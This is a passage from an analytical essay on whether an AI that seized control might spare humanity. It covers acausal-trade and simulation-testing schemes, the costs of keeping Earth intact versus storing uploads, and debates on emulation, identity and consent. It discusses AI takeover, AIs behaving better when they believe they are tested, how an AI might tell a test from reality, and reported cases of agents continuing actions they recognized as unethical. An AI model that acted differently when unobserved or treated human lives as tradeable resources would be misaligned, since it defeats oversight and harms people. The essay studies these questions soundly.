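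Matolcsi suggests harder terms for an AI that only wants to survive. It would have a guaranteed future if it handed power to a successor that shared human values, a 50% chance if it only spared people, and at most a 25% chance if it harmed them unnecessarily. He later conceded that this probably wouldn't work, because other simulators could make demands of the same AI.

### Trade between worlds that never meet

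Matolcsi regards his plan as a form of acausal trade. Such a trade could happen between two worlds that can never exchange a signal. In one, humans have succeeded and own galaxies. In the other, an AI that wants paperclips has taken over. The humans want the people in the other world to live, and the AI wants more paperclips to exist in any world. The humans predict what such an AI would do, for example by running a simulation. If they predict that it would spare its Earth in exchange for paperclips in their world, they fill ten of their own planets with them. The AI works out that they would do this, and spares its Earth. Both sides get something they value more than what they give up.

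The other world might be in a part of the universe too distant for light to reach, or it might be another branch of history. Under the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, when an event has more than one possible outcome, each outcome happens in a different branch.

Matolcsi was replying to Soares's post *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*. Soares argues that an AI would make such a trade only if it ended up with more paperclips, so the payment must depend on what the AI does. An agent gains nothing by cooperating with a rock that has "cooperate" written on it, because the rock will do the same thing whatever the agent does. People who release an AI they don't understand are like the rock, because they release it whether or not it will repay them. If they understood its mind well enough to release only an AI that would keep a bargain, they could probably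 build one that helped them without a bargain.

People also can't reward the AI out of what it gives them. Suppose they ask for half the universe and promise to use it to run many copies of the AI, which will receive 1% of the universe if they cooperate. An AI that agrees ends up with 51% of the universe instead of the 100% it would keep by refusing. Matolcsi's plan avoids both problems because the reward comes from a world where humans won without the AI's help, and they reward only the AIs that they have watched sparing people.

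In a discussion with Greenblatt, Soares put numbers on a version that works like insurance. Many civilisations don't yet know whether they will survive their own AIs, so each resolves to spend a millionth of its wealth on rescuing the others if it does survive. If one in a thousand survives, and distance, transaction costs and competing offers reduce the payment by another factor of a thousand, each lost civilisation gets

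10^−6 × 10^−3 × 10^−3 = 10^−12

of its universe. A trillionth is about what Greenblatt thinks it might take to keep everyone as emulations. It is less than a hundredth of what an AI would lose by delaying its expansion for a year, so this insurance would buy scans more easily than an intact Earth. Soares expected the true payment to be smaller still, partly because civilisations like ours might nearly all fail for the same reasons.

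### Whether enough civilisations win

These trades need branches where humanity wins, and Soares suspects there may be almost none. Someone might give humanity a 20% chance because they don't know how hard it is to build a friendly AI, but that doesn't mean humans win in 20% of the branches that start from today. Soares guesses that either winning or losing is nearly certain. If winning required 75 even-odds quantum events to all go humanity's way, it would happen in 2^−75 of the branches, about one in 4 × 10^22. Even if the winners gave up all of their 10^21 stars, they couldn't get one star for each losing branch.

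How rare can winners be before the deal fails? Let *q* be the share of civilisations that win, *B* the share of its wealth that each winner spends on rewards, and *c* the share that a real AI gives up by sparing people. If winners and AIs are equally rich, the rewards are large enough when

*qB* > (1 − *q*)*c*.

The number of tests doesn't affect whether the deal works, because running twice as many makes an AI more confident that it is in one but halves the reward the winners can give each AI. If the winners spend a ten-millionth of their wealth and a year's delay loses an AI one part in 5.5 billion, the deal works as long as about one civilisation in 550 wins. If they spent everything, one in 5.5 billion would be enough. The calculation leaves out the resources needed to run the tests.

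Matolcsi sees no reason to count only the branches that start from today. Counting from 200 years ago would include histories in which people prepared better, and a civilisation only roughly like humanity's could also run the tests. He would set some simulations in unusually incompetent societies, so that an AI in a world that seemed hopeless would still suspect that more capable people were watching. These points make Soares's figure of 2^−75 look far too pessimistic, although nobody knows the right number.

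### Whether the winners know what to offer

Winners who were very different from humanity would know less about the AI they were trying to influence. Soares points out that one AI might want paperclips and another giant gold obelisks, and that distant humans would struggle to tell which kind had killed their relatives. In Matolcsi's version they don't need to know, because they reward each simulated AI with whatever it wants. A real AI that wants obelisks can reason that, if it is in a test, its reward will be planets to build obelisks on.

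Soares replied that there are exponentially many AIs the winners might simulate, so any particular AI should think it far more likely that ordinary physics produced it than that somebody happened to simulate an AI exactly like it. Matolcsi answered that the AI knows no more than the winners do about which AIs really arise. If half of all civilisations win and each winner runs two tests, an AI that knows only this should be two-thirds confident that it is in a test. Learning its planet's gravity and that its creator is called Sam Altman shouldn't change its confidence, because these details are equally unlikely in a real world and a simulated one. They didn't settle the matter, and each offered to bet $100 on the verdict of outside judges.

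Matolcsi's answer is convincing for an AI that has just taken over and can't calculate which civilisations physics tends to produce. It becomes less convincing as the AI learns more, so his plan depends on the AI committing early.

### Whether they would pay

The winners might prefer to use their planets in their own universe. Soares guesses that one large flourishing universe is worth more than two half its size, in which case trading planets to save lives elsewhere would be a waste. Matolcsi agrees that giving up ten planets for one makes no sense for anyone maximizing total happiness. He would still make the trade because he doesn't want his friends and their children to die, and he thinks a small minority who felt the same would have enough resources for the whole scheme.

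They would have to feel the same long after the danger had passed. In *Things that could go wrong (version 2)* (2012), Nelson worried that people might lose the desire to keep their promises, or might keep a vague one in the most convenient way. His own promises had been vague. In 2007 he had suggested that people commit to asking a future friendly AI which promise would have been best, and then to keeping it, provided it took no more than about a hundred-thousandth of their resources. Matolcsi has a similar fear about himself. A million years from now, with everyone he loves safe, he might think ten planets too much to give, so he wants to bind himself in advance.

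The tests also raise an ethical problem, because the simulated people would have to live through an AI takeover. Nelson thought future rules about creating minds might forbid this. Matolcsi would use unconscious imitations or willing actors if possible, and would otherwise give the simulated people an afterlife good enough to make them glad they had existed. The AI would deserve the same consideration. But an AI in permanent misery could then infer that its world must be real, because such scrupulous people would never have created it for a test.

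### Telling a test from reality

Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI would easily recognize the real world, because the real world contains far more computing power than it takes to run the AI, and also contains an explanation of how the AI came to exist. If the AI made a superhumanly clever trade on the stock market, a billion human-level trades might follow within a day, and its developers couldn't fake those.

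These are good reasons to doubt that today's developers could fool a superintelligence, the plan that *What if we make it think it's in a simulation?* mainly addresses. They are much weaker reasons to doubt that a civilisation that owns galaxies could do it. Matolcsi points out that such a civilisation could alter what the AI perceives and even what it thinks, or could let real life evolve on real planets and watch from a distance. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a superintelligence might worry a little about simulators this powerful, but they doubt whether such simulators would care about humans.

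Current models behave differently when they suspect they are in a test. Habdank cites Anthropic's experiments on 16 models, in which Claude misbehaved less when it stated that it was in a test and more when it stated that the situation was real. On this basis, he proposes giving AIs a worldview in which someone runs the universe from outside to train humanity and sees everything. He offers this as a hypothesis for experiments, not as a claim about reality. The evidence so far concerns tests by developers, which models encounter all the time, and even those don't guarantee good behaviour. During security evaluations in 2026, OpenAI agents recognized that their actions were unethical and continued anyway.

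An AI that couldn't tell whether it was in a test might spare people for now, build enough computers to find out, and kill the people if it became confident that it wasn't. Under Matolcsi's rules, this AI would fail, because it must make a binding promise before it investigates. To make the promise binding, it would have to ensure that all its more intelligent successors kept it, which humans don't know how to do for AIs either. Matolcsi would let it take as long as it needed to work out how, but an AI that had rivals or wanted to expand quickly might not take the time.

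Nelson noted that the AI might also never consider the offer, because it could destroy the world before it thought about simulations. He added that people who hear simulation arguments don't change how they live. He found a parallel in a 2004 paper by the philosopher Adam Elga, in which Dr. Evil learns that he may be a duplicate who faces torture unless he surrenders. Elga concluded that a rational Dr. Evil should surrender, but was "not entirely comfortable" with this. Nelson suspected that Elga wouldn't have surrendered.

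### Simulators with other tastes

An AI that thought it might be in a simulation would still have to guess what its simulators wanted. Soares asks why they wouldn't reward it for pursuing its own goals well, or for making molecular corkscrews. Yudkowsky and Soares add that some alien might be upset if the AI didn't kill humans. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Habdank cites, argued that people who might be in a simulation should try to be more entertaining and care less about others. It would be alarming if a superintelligence followed that advice.

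Matolcsi replies that few beings would bother to simulate the Earth at the time humans build AI. The most likely to do so are the descendants of a civilisation like humanity's, or the AIs that replaced one, and the descendants have at least as good a reason as the AIs. This makes rewards for sparing people more likely than rewards for killing them, but it doesn't establish that the probability exceeds 1 in 11.

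Turchin argues that an AI that spares people can still kill them later if it finds a reason to, whereas extinction is irreversible. That is a sensible reason for caution when the AI loses little by waiting. But an AI that has stored everyone's brain can also change its mind later, so the same reasoning could lead it to keep the scans and use the Earth. Turchin's message even includes a section titled "Kill us in reversible way".

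### What the buyer wants

An AI could sell copies of the same stored scan to many buyers, including kind aliens who could bring the people back to life and curious ones who could study them. Living people on an intact Earth would suit only a buyer who specifically wanted that. Soares expects some buyers to have reasons very unlike human ones. He considers it fair to say that an AI has killed everyone if all that remains is data for sale.

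Buyers in this universe would also arrive late. Matolcsi argues that the nearest expanding civilisation is probably at least 100 million light years away, or it would have reached the Earth already. If that civilisation and the AI set out towards each other now at nearly the speed of light, they would meet in about 50 million years. The AI could keep scans that long with very little material or energy. Aliens who thought a person can't survive the loss of their body would want the AI to keep people physically alive, but they couldn't get here in time to ask. They would have to rely on the AI predicting that they would give it something in return.

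People who test AIs in simulations could demand more than stored brain scans. Matolcsi would reward an AI mainly for keeping people alive, and less for keeping uploads. Turchin thinks anyone who commits to running such tests should state that merely freezing all humans doesn't count as friendly. An AI that took these tests seriously would leave people alive, but one that expected only to meet aliens would have no reason to do more than store whatever it could sell them.

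The AI might not store everyone. If collecting and scanning all of humanity delayed its expansion by two days, it would lose about a billion stars, and the single star in Soares's example wouldn't nearly make up for that. An AI that wanted something to sell could scan a few thousand people while its other machines continued expanding, and a buyer who only wanted specimens might be satisfied with those scans.

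## Uploads, shelters or an intact Earth

An AI that had some reason to keep people, whether because it cared about them slightly or hoped for a reward, would have to choose what to keep. It could leave the Earth intact, move living people into shelters or a space station, run everyone as emulations, or store their scans without running them. The figures below are rough estimates of how much each option would use, as a share of all the resources that an AI spreading between galaxies could reach.

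| What the AI does | Rough cost | What survives | What people lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the Earth intact | Up to a billionth | Bodies, children, societies, everyday choices and other species | Control over their future |
| Keeps living people in shelters or a space station | About a hundred-billionth, from a month's delay | Bodies, some social life, and children if the AI allows them | Also their homes, most other species and the choice of where to live |
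| Runs emulations | About a trillionth | Memories, characters and friendships, if emulations are conscious and are the same people | Also their bodies, pregnancy and birth, and any choice in the matter if the AI doesn't ask |
| Stores scans | Slightly less, because it saves the power to run them | A record of each brain | All experience, unless somebody runs the scans later |

Turchin suggested the space station in an online discussion, as a middle way between preserving the Earth and storing data. Everyone would get an apartment. He estimates that the station would take about 1,000 cubic kilometres of material, or some 120 cubic metres per person. That is a billionth of the Earth's volume, and a single asteroid 12 kilometres across contains enough. Even if the population grew a thousandfold, the station would need only a millionth of the Earth's volume, so whether people could have children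 there would depend on the AI's goals rather than the supply of material.

Other species would mostly die unless the AI left the Earth intact. A reader commenting on Redwood Research's notes on deaths from a takeover pointed out that an AI might care about humans no more than about whales or chimpanzees. Saving them all would take far more resources than saving humans, because there are so many animals and they depend on one another in complicated ways. Greenblatt thought an AI would more naturally care most about what humans wanted, but he accepted the point. An AI that did care about whales would have a good reason to leave the Earth intact, since doing so would save every species and take no more resources than doing it for one.

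Stored scans are the option least certain to save anyone. Greenblatt agrees that an upload is dead if nobody ever unpauses it, but he expects that an AI with any motive to run its uploads would do so, because running them takes so few resources. The scans might also be incomplete. Gizmodo's *This Survey Asked Neuroscientists If Memories Can Be Extracted From the Dead* reports that neuroscientists gave a median estimate of around 40% for the chance of emulating a whole brain from preserved tissue, though their answers varied widely.

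### How cheap emulation helps and harms

If emulating human minds takes few resources, an AI with some interest in them is less likely to let them all disappear. But it may then have no reason to keep human bodies.

Suppose each of three AIs sets aside a fixed share of its resources for a wish about humans. The first wants human minds to continue, the second wants human bodies to live on, and the third wants people to survive in whatever way they would choose. Given the resource requirements above, they would make these choices.

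| Share set aside for humans | Wants minds to continue | Wants bodies to go on living | Wants what people would choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trillionth | Emulations | Keeps nobody | Emulations of those who would accept it |
| A ten-billionth | Emulations | Shelters | Shelters, or emulation for those who prefer it |
| A billionth | Emulations | Shelters | An intact Earth, or emulation for those who prefer it |

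The AI that wants minds to continue saves everyone's mind with a trillionth of its resources, which is too little to save anyone's body. It would still upload people if it set aside a thousand times more, because bodies add nothing it wants. It would use the extra for more minds or better virtual worlds. If emulation were impossible, this AI would have to keep people's brains alive, and it could do so by building shelters with a ten-billionth of its resources. Emulation therefore lets people survive under an AI that sets aside only a trillionth, but they lose their bodies under AIs that would otherwise have built shelters.

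The AI that wants bodies has a similar blind spot. It never leaves the Earth intact, because shelters already give it everything it wants.

Another of Greenblatt's readers thought an AI that wanted humans might settle for imitations with nobody's memories, which would take fewer resources than emulating real people, just as someone who wants a pet can settle for a plush toy. The reader doubted that desires are typically so specific that only the real thing can satisfy them.

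### Would an AI upload people or leave them alive?

A commenter who argued with Greenblatt about this at length thought that leaving people alive, in a way clearly better than death, was a very narrow target for an AI to hit. The commenter argued that scans would appeal to more buyers and would let the AI rebuild the solar system afterwards for anyone who wanted to see humans living in it, so it would lose only the buyers who insisted on the original.

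The commenter also thought people might be better off as uploads. It isn't obvious that they would prefer a bare shelter to a much richer simulated life, and an AI might reasonably decide that it knew what they would want if they thought about it for a month. Even a kind superintelligence might act for people's good without asking their permission, as people do when they care for a tree.

Greenblatt replied that the AI would gain very little by uploading people, because gathering everyone up would delay it about as much whether or not it uploaded them. He also expected that an AI that went to this trouble would do so largely because people wanted to live, so it would naturally avoid uploading those who regarded uploading as death, unless it had no better option. And he would find it surprising if the highest bidder wanted something done to humans that they considered nearly as bad as being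 killed.

The commenter accepted that the initial delay was the main issue, but they still disagreed about how naturally an AI, or a buyer, would come to respect what humans wanted.

Greenblatt seems right that keeping people alive would take few resources, but an AI that sees no difference between a person and an upload would choose uploads for even a small saving. His argument depends on the AI caring about people's wishes, not merely about having some humans around.

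An AI can scan a living person later, but it can't restore the original brain after a destructive scan. The commenter's point about options is still weaker than it looks, because living people would age and change before a later scan. A buyer who wanted humanity exactly as it was at the takeover would then get less of what they wanted. A superintelligence might avoid the choice by inventing a scan that left the brain unharmed. It could then store everyone's scan and leave the people alive.

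### Whether an emulation would be conscious

Uploading is much worse than living in a shelter if it kills the person. In *Mind Uploading* (2014), the philosopher David Chalmers asks separately whether the upload would be conscious and whether it would be the same person. A conscious being has experiences, but a program might behave exactly like someone in pain without feeling anything.

Biological theorists hold that only biological systems can be conscious. The philosopher John Searle argued in 1980 that a program can't understand anything, just as a simulated rainstorm can't leave anyone drenched. Functionalists, including Chalmers, hold that consciousness depends on how a system's parts affect one another, whatever the parts are made of. Chalmers grants that nobody knows how silicon could produce experience, but points out that nobody knows how neurons do it either. He agrees that simulated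 rain isn't wet, but a simulated computer is a computer, so some properties carry over into a simulation. He thinks consciousness is one of them.

In his main argument, he imagines tiny machines that replace a person's neurons one by one with circuits that respond exactly as the neurons did. The person behaves normally throughout and says that nothing has changed. There are three possibilities.

- Consciousness vanishes suddenly. Then a single neuron, or some part of one, makes the difference between a full inner life and none, which is very hard to believe.
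- Consciousness fades. Halfway through, the person might see only in black and white while sincerely describing a red sunset. They would be badly wrong about their own experience, although their mind was working as well as ever.
- Consciousness stays. Chalmers thinks this is by far the most plausible, and infers that a complete emulation would be conscious too.

Someone who thinks consciousness depends on biology can accept that experience would fade as circuits replaced neurons. The circuits control what the person says, so they would produce the same cheerful reports whether or not any experience was left, which makes the reports poor evidence. Chalmers concedes that this is logically possible, but he expects people to stop taking it seriously once they have friends and relatives with partly artificial brains. If an AI scanned everyone within a month of taking over, though, nobody would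 have the years of familiarity he describes.

The argument also requires each new part to behave exactly like the one it replaces. The coarsest brain models might hold a conversation or do a job without matching the brain that closely, so the case for consciousness is stronger for emulations that need more computing power than for those that need the least.

If the biological theorists are right, a scan that destroys the brain ends the person's experience for good, and 8.2 billion emulations would only be a detailed record of an extinct species. The emulations would be conscious if the functionalists are right, but that leaves open whether each one is the same person who was scanned.

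### Whether it would be the same person

Chalmers uses the example of a perfect twin to show that an upload could be conscious without the original person surviving. The twin would have the same organization and the same kinds of experience as the original, but sparing the twin wouldn't keep the original from being killed. He gives one argument for and one against the view that a person survives uploading.

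The pessimistic argument starts with a scan that creates a digital double of Dave without harming his brain. The biological Dave will naturally think of himself as the real one, with a right to Dave's house and friends. If the double isn't Dave in this case, it is hard to see how destroying Dave's brain could turn the double into him.

The optimistic argument that a person can survive uploading starts with Dave, who has 1% of his brain replaced with digital parts each month. It seems absurd that any one month's replacement could kill him, so he is still Dave after 100 months, when his brain is wholly digital. If the same process took hours, then seconds, it would approach an instant scan. A pessimist can answer that the stages in between matter, as they may for a ship whose owners replace its planks one at a time. Chalmers leans towards optimism but says he would hesitate before a destructive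 upload, and he regards gradual replacement as the safest method.

In *Divided Minds and the Nature of Persons*, Parfit thought the question of whether you would survive being copied rested on a mistake. He describes a scanner that destroys your body while recording every cell, and a machine on another planet that builds an exact living copy, your Replica. He then imagines operations that replace 1%, 50% or 99% of your cells. If there were always a definite answer to whether you survived, a few cells somewhere in that range would have to make the difference between life and death, and nobody could ever discover which ones. He concludes that there is no further fact to discover. Similarly, when people start a club with the same name and rules as one that closed years before, they can know everything that happened without settling whether it is the same club.

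Parfit concludes that ordinary survival is about as bad as being destroyed and having a Replica. In an extract from his book *Reasons and Persons*, he puts this more positively, saying that destruction and replication are about as good as ordinary survival.

| View | A destructive scan, then one emulation | Several buyers each run a copy |
|---|---|---|
| Only biological systems are conscious | Nobody experiences anything | Nobody experiences anything |
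| A person is a particular brain or body | The person dies and a conscious copy lives | The person dies and several copies live |
| A person continues through memories and character | The person survives | The person branches, and can't be identical to every copy |
| A person continues as their closest successor | The person survives | There may be no single closest successor |
| Parfit's view | What matters about survival continues | What matters continues several times over |

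Goldwater (2021), in *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, argues that uploading is possible only if a mind is an abstract object, like a novel, rather than a particular thing, like one printed copy. A person could then have many instances, as a novel has many copies. He considers this incompatible with the leading theories of personal identity.

Parfit's view is the most comforting for people facing an upload, but it was about a living copy, so it helps only if a computer can also be conscious. It is less comforting if the scan is only stored. In a reply to critics, Parfit (1987) imagines that he is about to die and that his Replica promises to look after his children and write the book he has planned. An archived scan can do neither, and it might be stored for 50 million years before anyone bought it.

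Philosophers are divided on whether a person would survive teletransportation of the kind Parfit described. In a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers, cited by Chalmers, 38% accepted or leaned towards survival and 31% towards death. Among those who held that psychological continuity makes someone the same person, 67% chose survival, compared with 12% of those who held a biological view. The survey didn't ask about uploading, but fewer would probably expect to survive it, since it also requires a computer to be conscious.

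An AI that wanted these particular people to survive should take such doubts seriously. If it thought uploading had even a 1% chance of being death, the expected loss from uploading everyone would be 82 million lives, which it could avoid by building shelters. A superintelligence might settle the question, but it could keep people alive until it had, and then offer them the gradual method.

### Consent and the price of two planets

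Redwood Research counts an upload as a death if the person never agreed to it and would reject it on reflection, even if they object only to what happens to them afterwards. Greenblatt was tempted to be more lenient about people who would eventually accept being uploaded, but he thought the question was messy and made little difference to his estimates.

It is hard to know whose reflection should count. An emulation might say it was glad the AI had scanned it, but this is the dead person's approval only if the emulation is that person. The AI could also have altered the emulation to be content. Asking people before scanning them avoids both problems.

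Even if an AI asks people for consent before uploading them, it controls the alternatives. A commenter responding to Greenblatt imagined an AI that let people choose between death, a modest life in a shelter, and an upload with a thousand times the standard of living. Most might choose the upload, but the commenter called this ambiguous consent at best. A free choice would require a decent life for those who refused, which an AI could easily provide with the resources of a few stars. Another reader thought many people, particularly religious people who expect their souls to live on, would rather die than have an AI upload them and trade them to aliens to keep in a zoo.

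Under Matolcsi's plan to reward AIs that spare people in simulations, he would give ten planets to an AI that left humans alone. He would give two to an AI that killed everyone physically and ran their uploads, but only if his superintelligent advisers assured him that the uploads had experiences like those of the originals. He would deduct something for each person killed during the takeover, but if the AI permanently left some humans alive and free, he would still give it two planets, the same as for conscious uploads of everyone.

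These prices affect what an AI would do. Let *p* again be its credence that it is in one of his tests. Leaving people alone gives up one planet if the world is real, while uploading them gives up almost nothing. If delays are ignored, leaving them alone is the better choice when

10*p* − (1 − *p*) > 2*p*, or *p* > 1/9.

If Matolcsi offered nothing for uploads, an AI would leave people alone if its credence was above 1/11, or about 9%. His offer of two planets leads every AI with a lower credence to upload people it would otherwise have let die. But it also leads AIs with a credence between about 9% and 11% to upload people instead of leaving them alone. If he offered nine planets for uploads, an AI would leave people alone only if its credence was above 50%. Offering nine planets would therefore put far more living bodies at risk than offering two, without saving any more minds.

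### What matters besides the minds

If emulations are conscious and are the people they seem to be, then on some views an AI would destroy little of importance by replacing every body with an emulation.

According to Nebel's *Conservatisms about the Valuable* (2021), classical utilitarians believe that morality can require ending one worthwhile life to create another. They judge outcomes by the total amount of good experience. At the lowest estimate of the power a mind needs, one person's share of an intact Earth's sunlight could run about 4,000 emulations. If each emulation had a life as good as a living person's, keeping the Earth would mean giving up about 4,000 good lives for every one it preserved. One of Greenblatt's readers reasoned similarly and suspected that, on reflection, they would most prefer a universe without biological humans. The reader found this "kind of heretical" but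 wasn't convinced it was wrong.

By the same arithmetic, an AI that counted only experiences would also replace the emulations once it could design minds that were happier or used less power. Someone who objects to this probably thinks that particular people matter, not just their experiences. That view gives a reason to preserve uploaded people, but not their bodies if they can live without them.

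The political philosopher G. A. Cohen gave a reason to go further in *Rescuing conservatism* (2011), which defends a bias towards keeping valuable things that already exist, even when something more valuable could replace them. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, illustrate this bias with Michelangelo's *David*. If Michelangelo could have made a better statue by destroying *David* and reusing its material, Cohen would still want him to keep *David*, because making the exchange would mean valuing the statue only for the beauty it contains.

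Cohen applied this to humans. He thought they have a kind of value worth preserving, and that we have a further reason to preserve them because "they are us". He also wanted to keep some of humanity's bad features, possibly including envy. He imagined a man who gradually replaces his flesh, including parts of his brain, with perfect artificial substitutes, and called it "surely a ghastly scenario". Chalmers says he would happily undergo gradual uploading, which is very similar.

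Cohen's argument has gaps as a defence of biological humanity. Pugh and colleagues point out that only particular people exist now, not an abstract "humanity", and that future people don't exist yet. The bias may therefore protect the living without giving anyone a reason to ensure that they have descendants. They suggest that people might instead value human nature for its long shared history. *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* (2021) argues that someone who wants to maximize value can also count historical significance as valuable in itself. An AI with such a goal might keep biological humans, though perhaps only a few, since a small population has the same ancestry as a large one.

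Nebel objects that Cohen's principle gives no reason to reverse a change once it has happened. If All Souls, the Oxford college Cohen wanted to preserve, turned itself into a Christian rock record label, the principle would give some reason to preserve the label but none to bring back the old college. Similarly, once an AI had uploaded everyone, the principle would favor keeping the emulated society over rebuilding human bodies.

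Nebel proposes that we should preserve something worth caring about when, and because, preserving it is good for the thing itself. This gives us a good reason not to kill a person to make room for a happier one. But it gives us no reason to create new people, so it supports preserving biological humanity in the long run only if a family line or a species can itself fare well or badly. Nebel is inclined to think that ecosystems and friendships can, and the idea doesn't seem any stranger when applied to a line of descent.

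Cohen also allowed other values to outweigh his bias, and he thought justice always did. If an AI could save people only by uploading them, he could consistently have accepted uploading with regret. His argument is more useful against an AI that has a choice, because following the bias would then take no more than a billionth of its resources.

People's own wish to stay as they are is a simpler reason to leave them their bodies, because it requires no theory about consciousness, identity or the value of the species. Pugh and colleagues consider an argument based on the value individuals place on their own features, and find it too narrow to be a general objection to human enhancement. It works only against compulsion, which most defenders of enhancement already oppose. But an AI that scanned everyone without asking would be compelling them, so the narrow argument is enough in this case.

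It doesn't guarantee that biological humanity will continue, because everyone might choose to upload. Greenblatt wouldn't call that extinction if people understood what they were choosing, and it is hard to see who would have reason to complain.

### What the goal would have to name

A goal that protected biological humanity would have to rule out several cheaper substitutes.

| What the goal protects | How an AI could satisfy it cheaply |
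|---|---|
| Human minds | Run emulations and let every body die |
| The human species | Keep a few thousand people, or restart humanity later from genetic data |
| Everyone now alive | House them comfortably but prevent births |
| Everyone now alive and any children they choose to have | Move them into shelters and use up the Earth |
| All these people, on an Earth with its other species | Persuade or alter them until they ask to leave |

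Matolcsi's terms for the full ten planets cover almost everything in the table. The AI must leave people free on Earth, intervene only as much as it takes to stop them from destroying themselves, and let the next generation grow up and have children. He offers up to ten more planets for improvements to the Earth that its inhabitants don't really disapprove of.

The persuasion in the last row is the hardest to rule out, because a superintelligence could probably talk most people into anything. Forbidding all change would be a poor solution because it would stop people from curing diseases or from uploading themselves after careful thought. Even Cohen, who wanted All Souls to keep its character, didn't want it to stay exactly the same. The goal would have to let people refuse an upload or a move for as long as they lived, even if the AI was certain they would thank it afterwards. It would also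 have to forbid the AI from wearing down their refusal.
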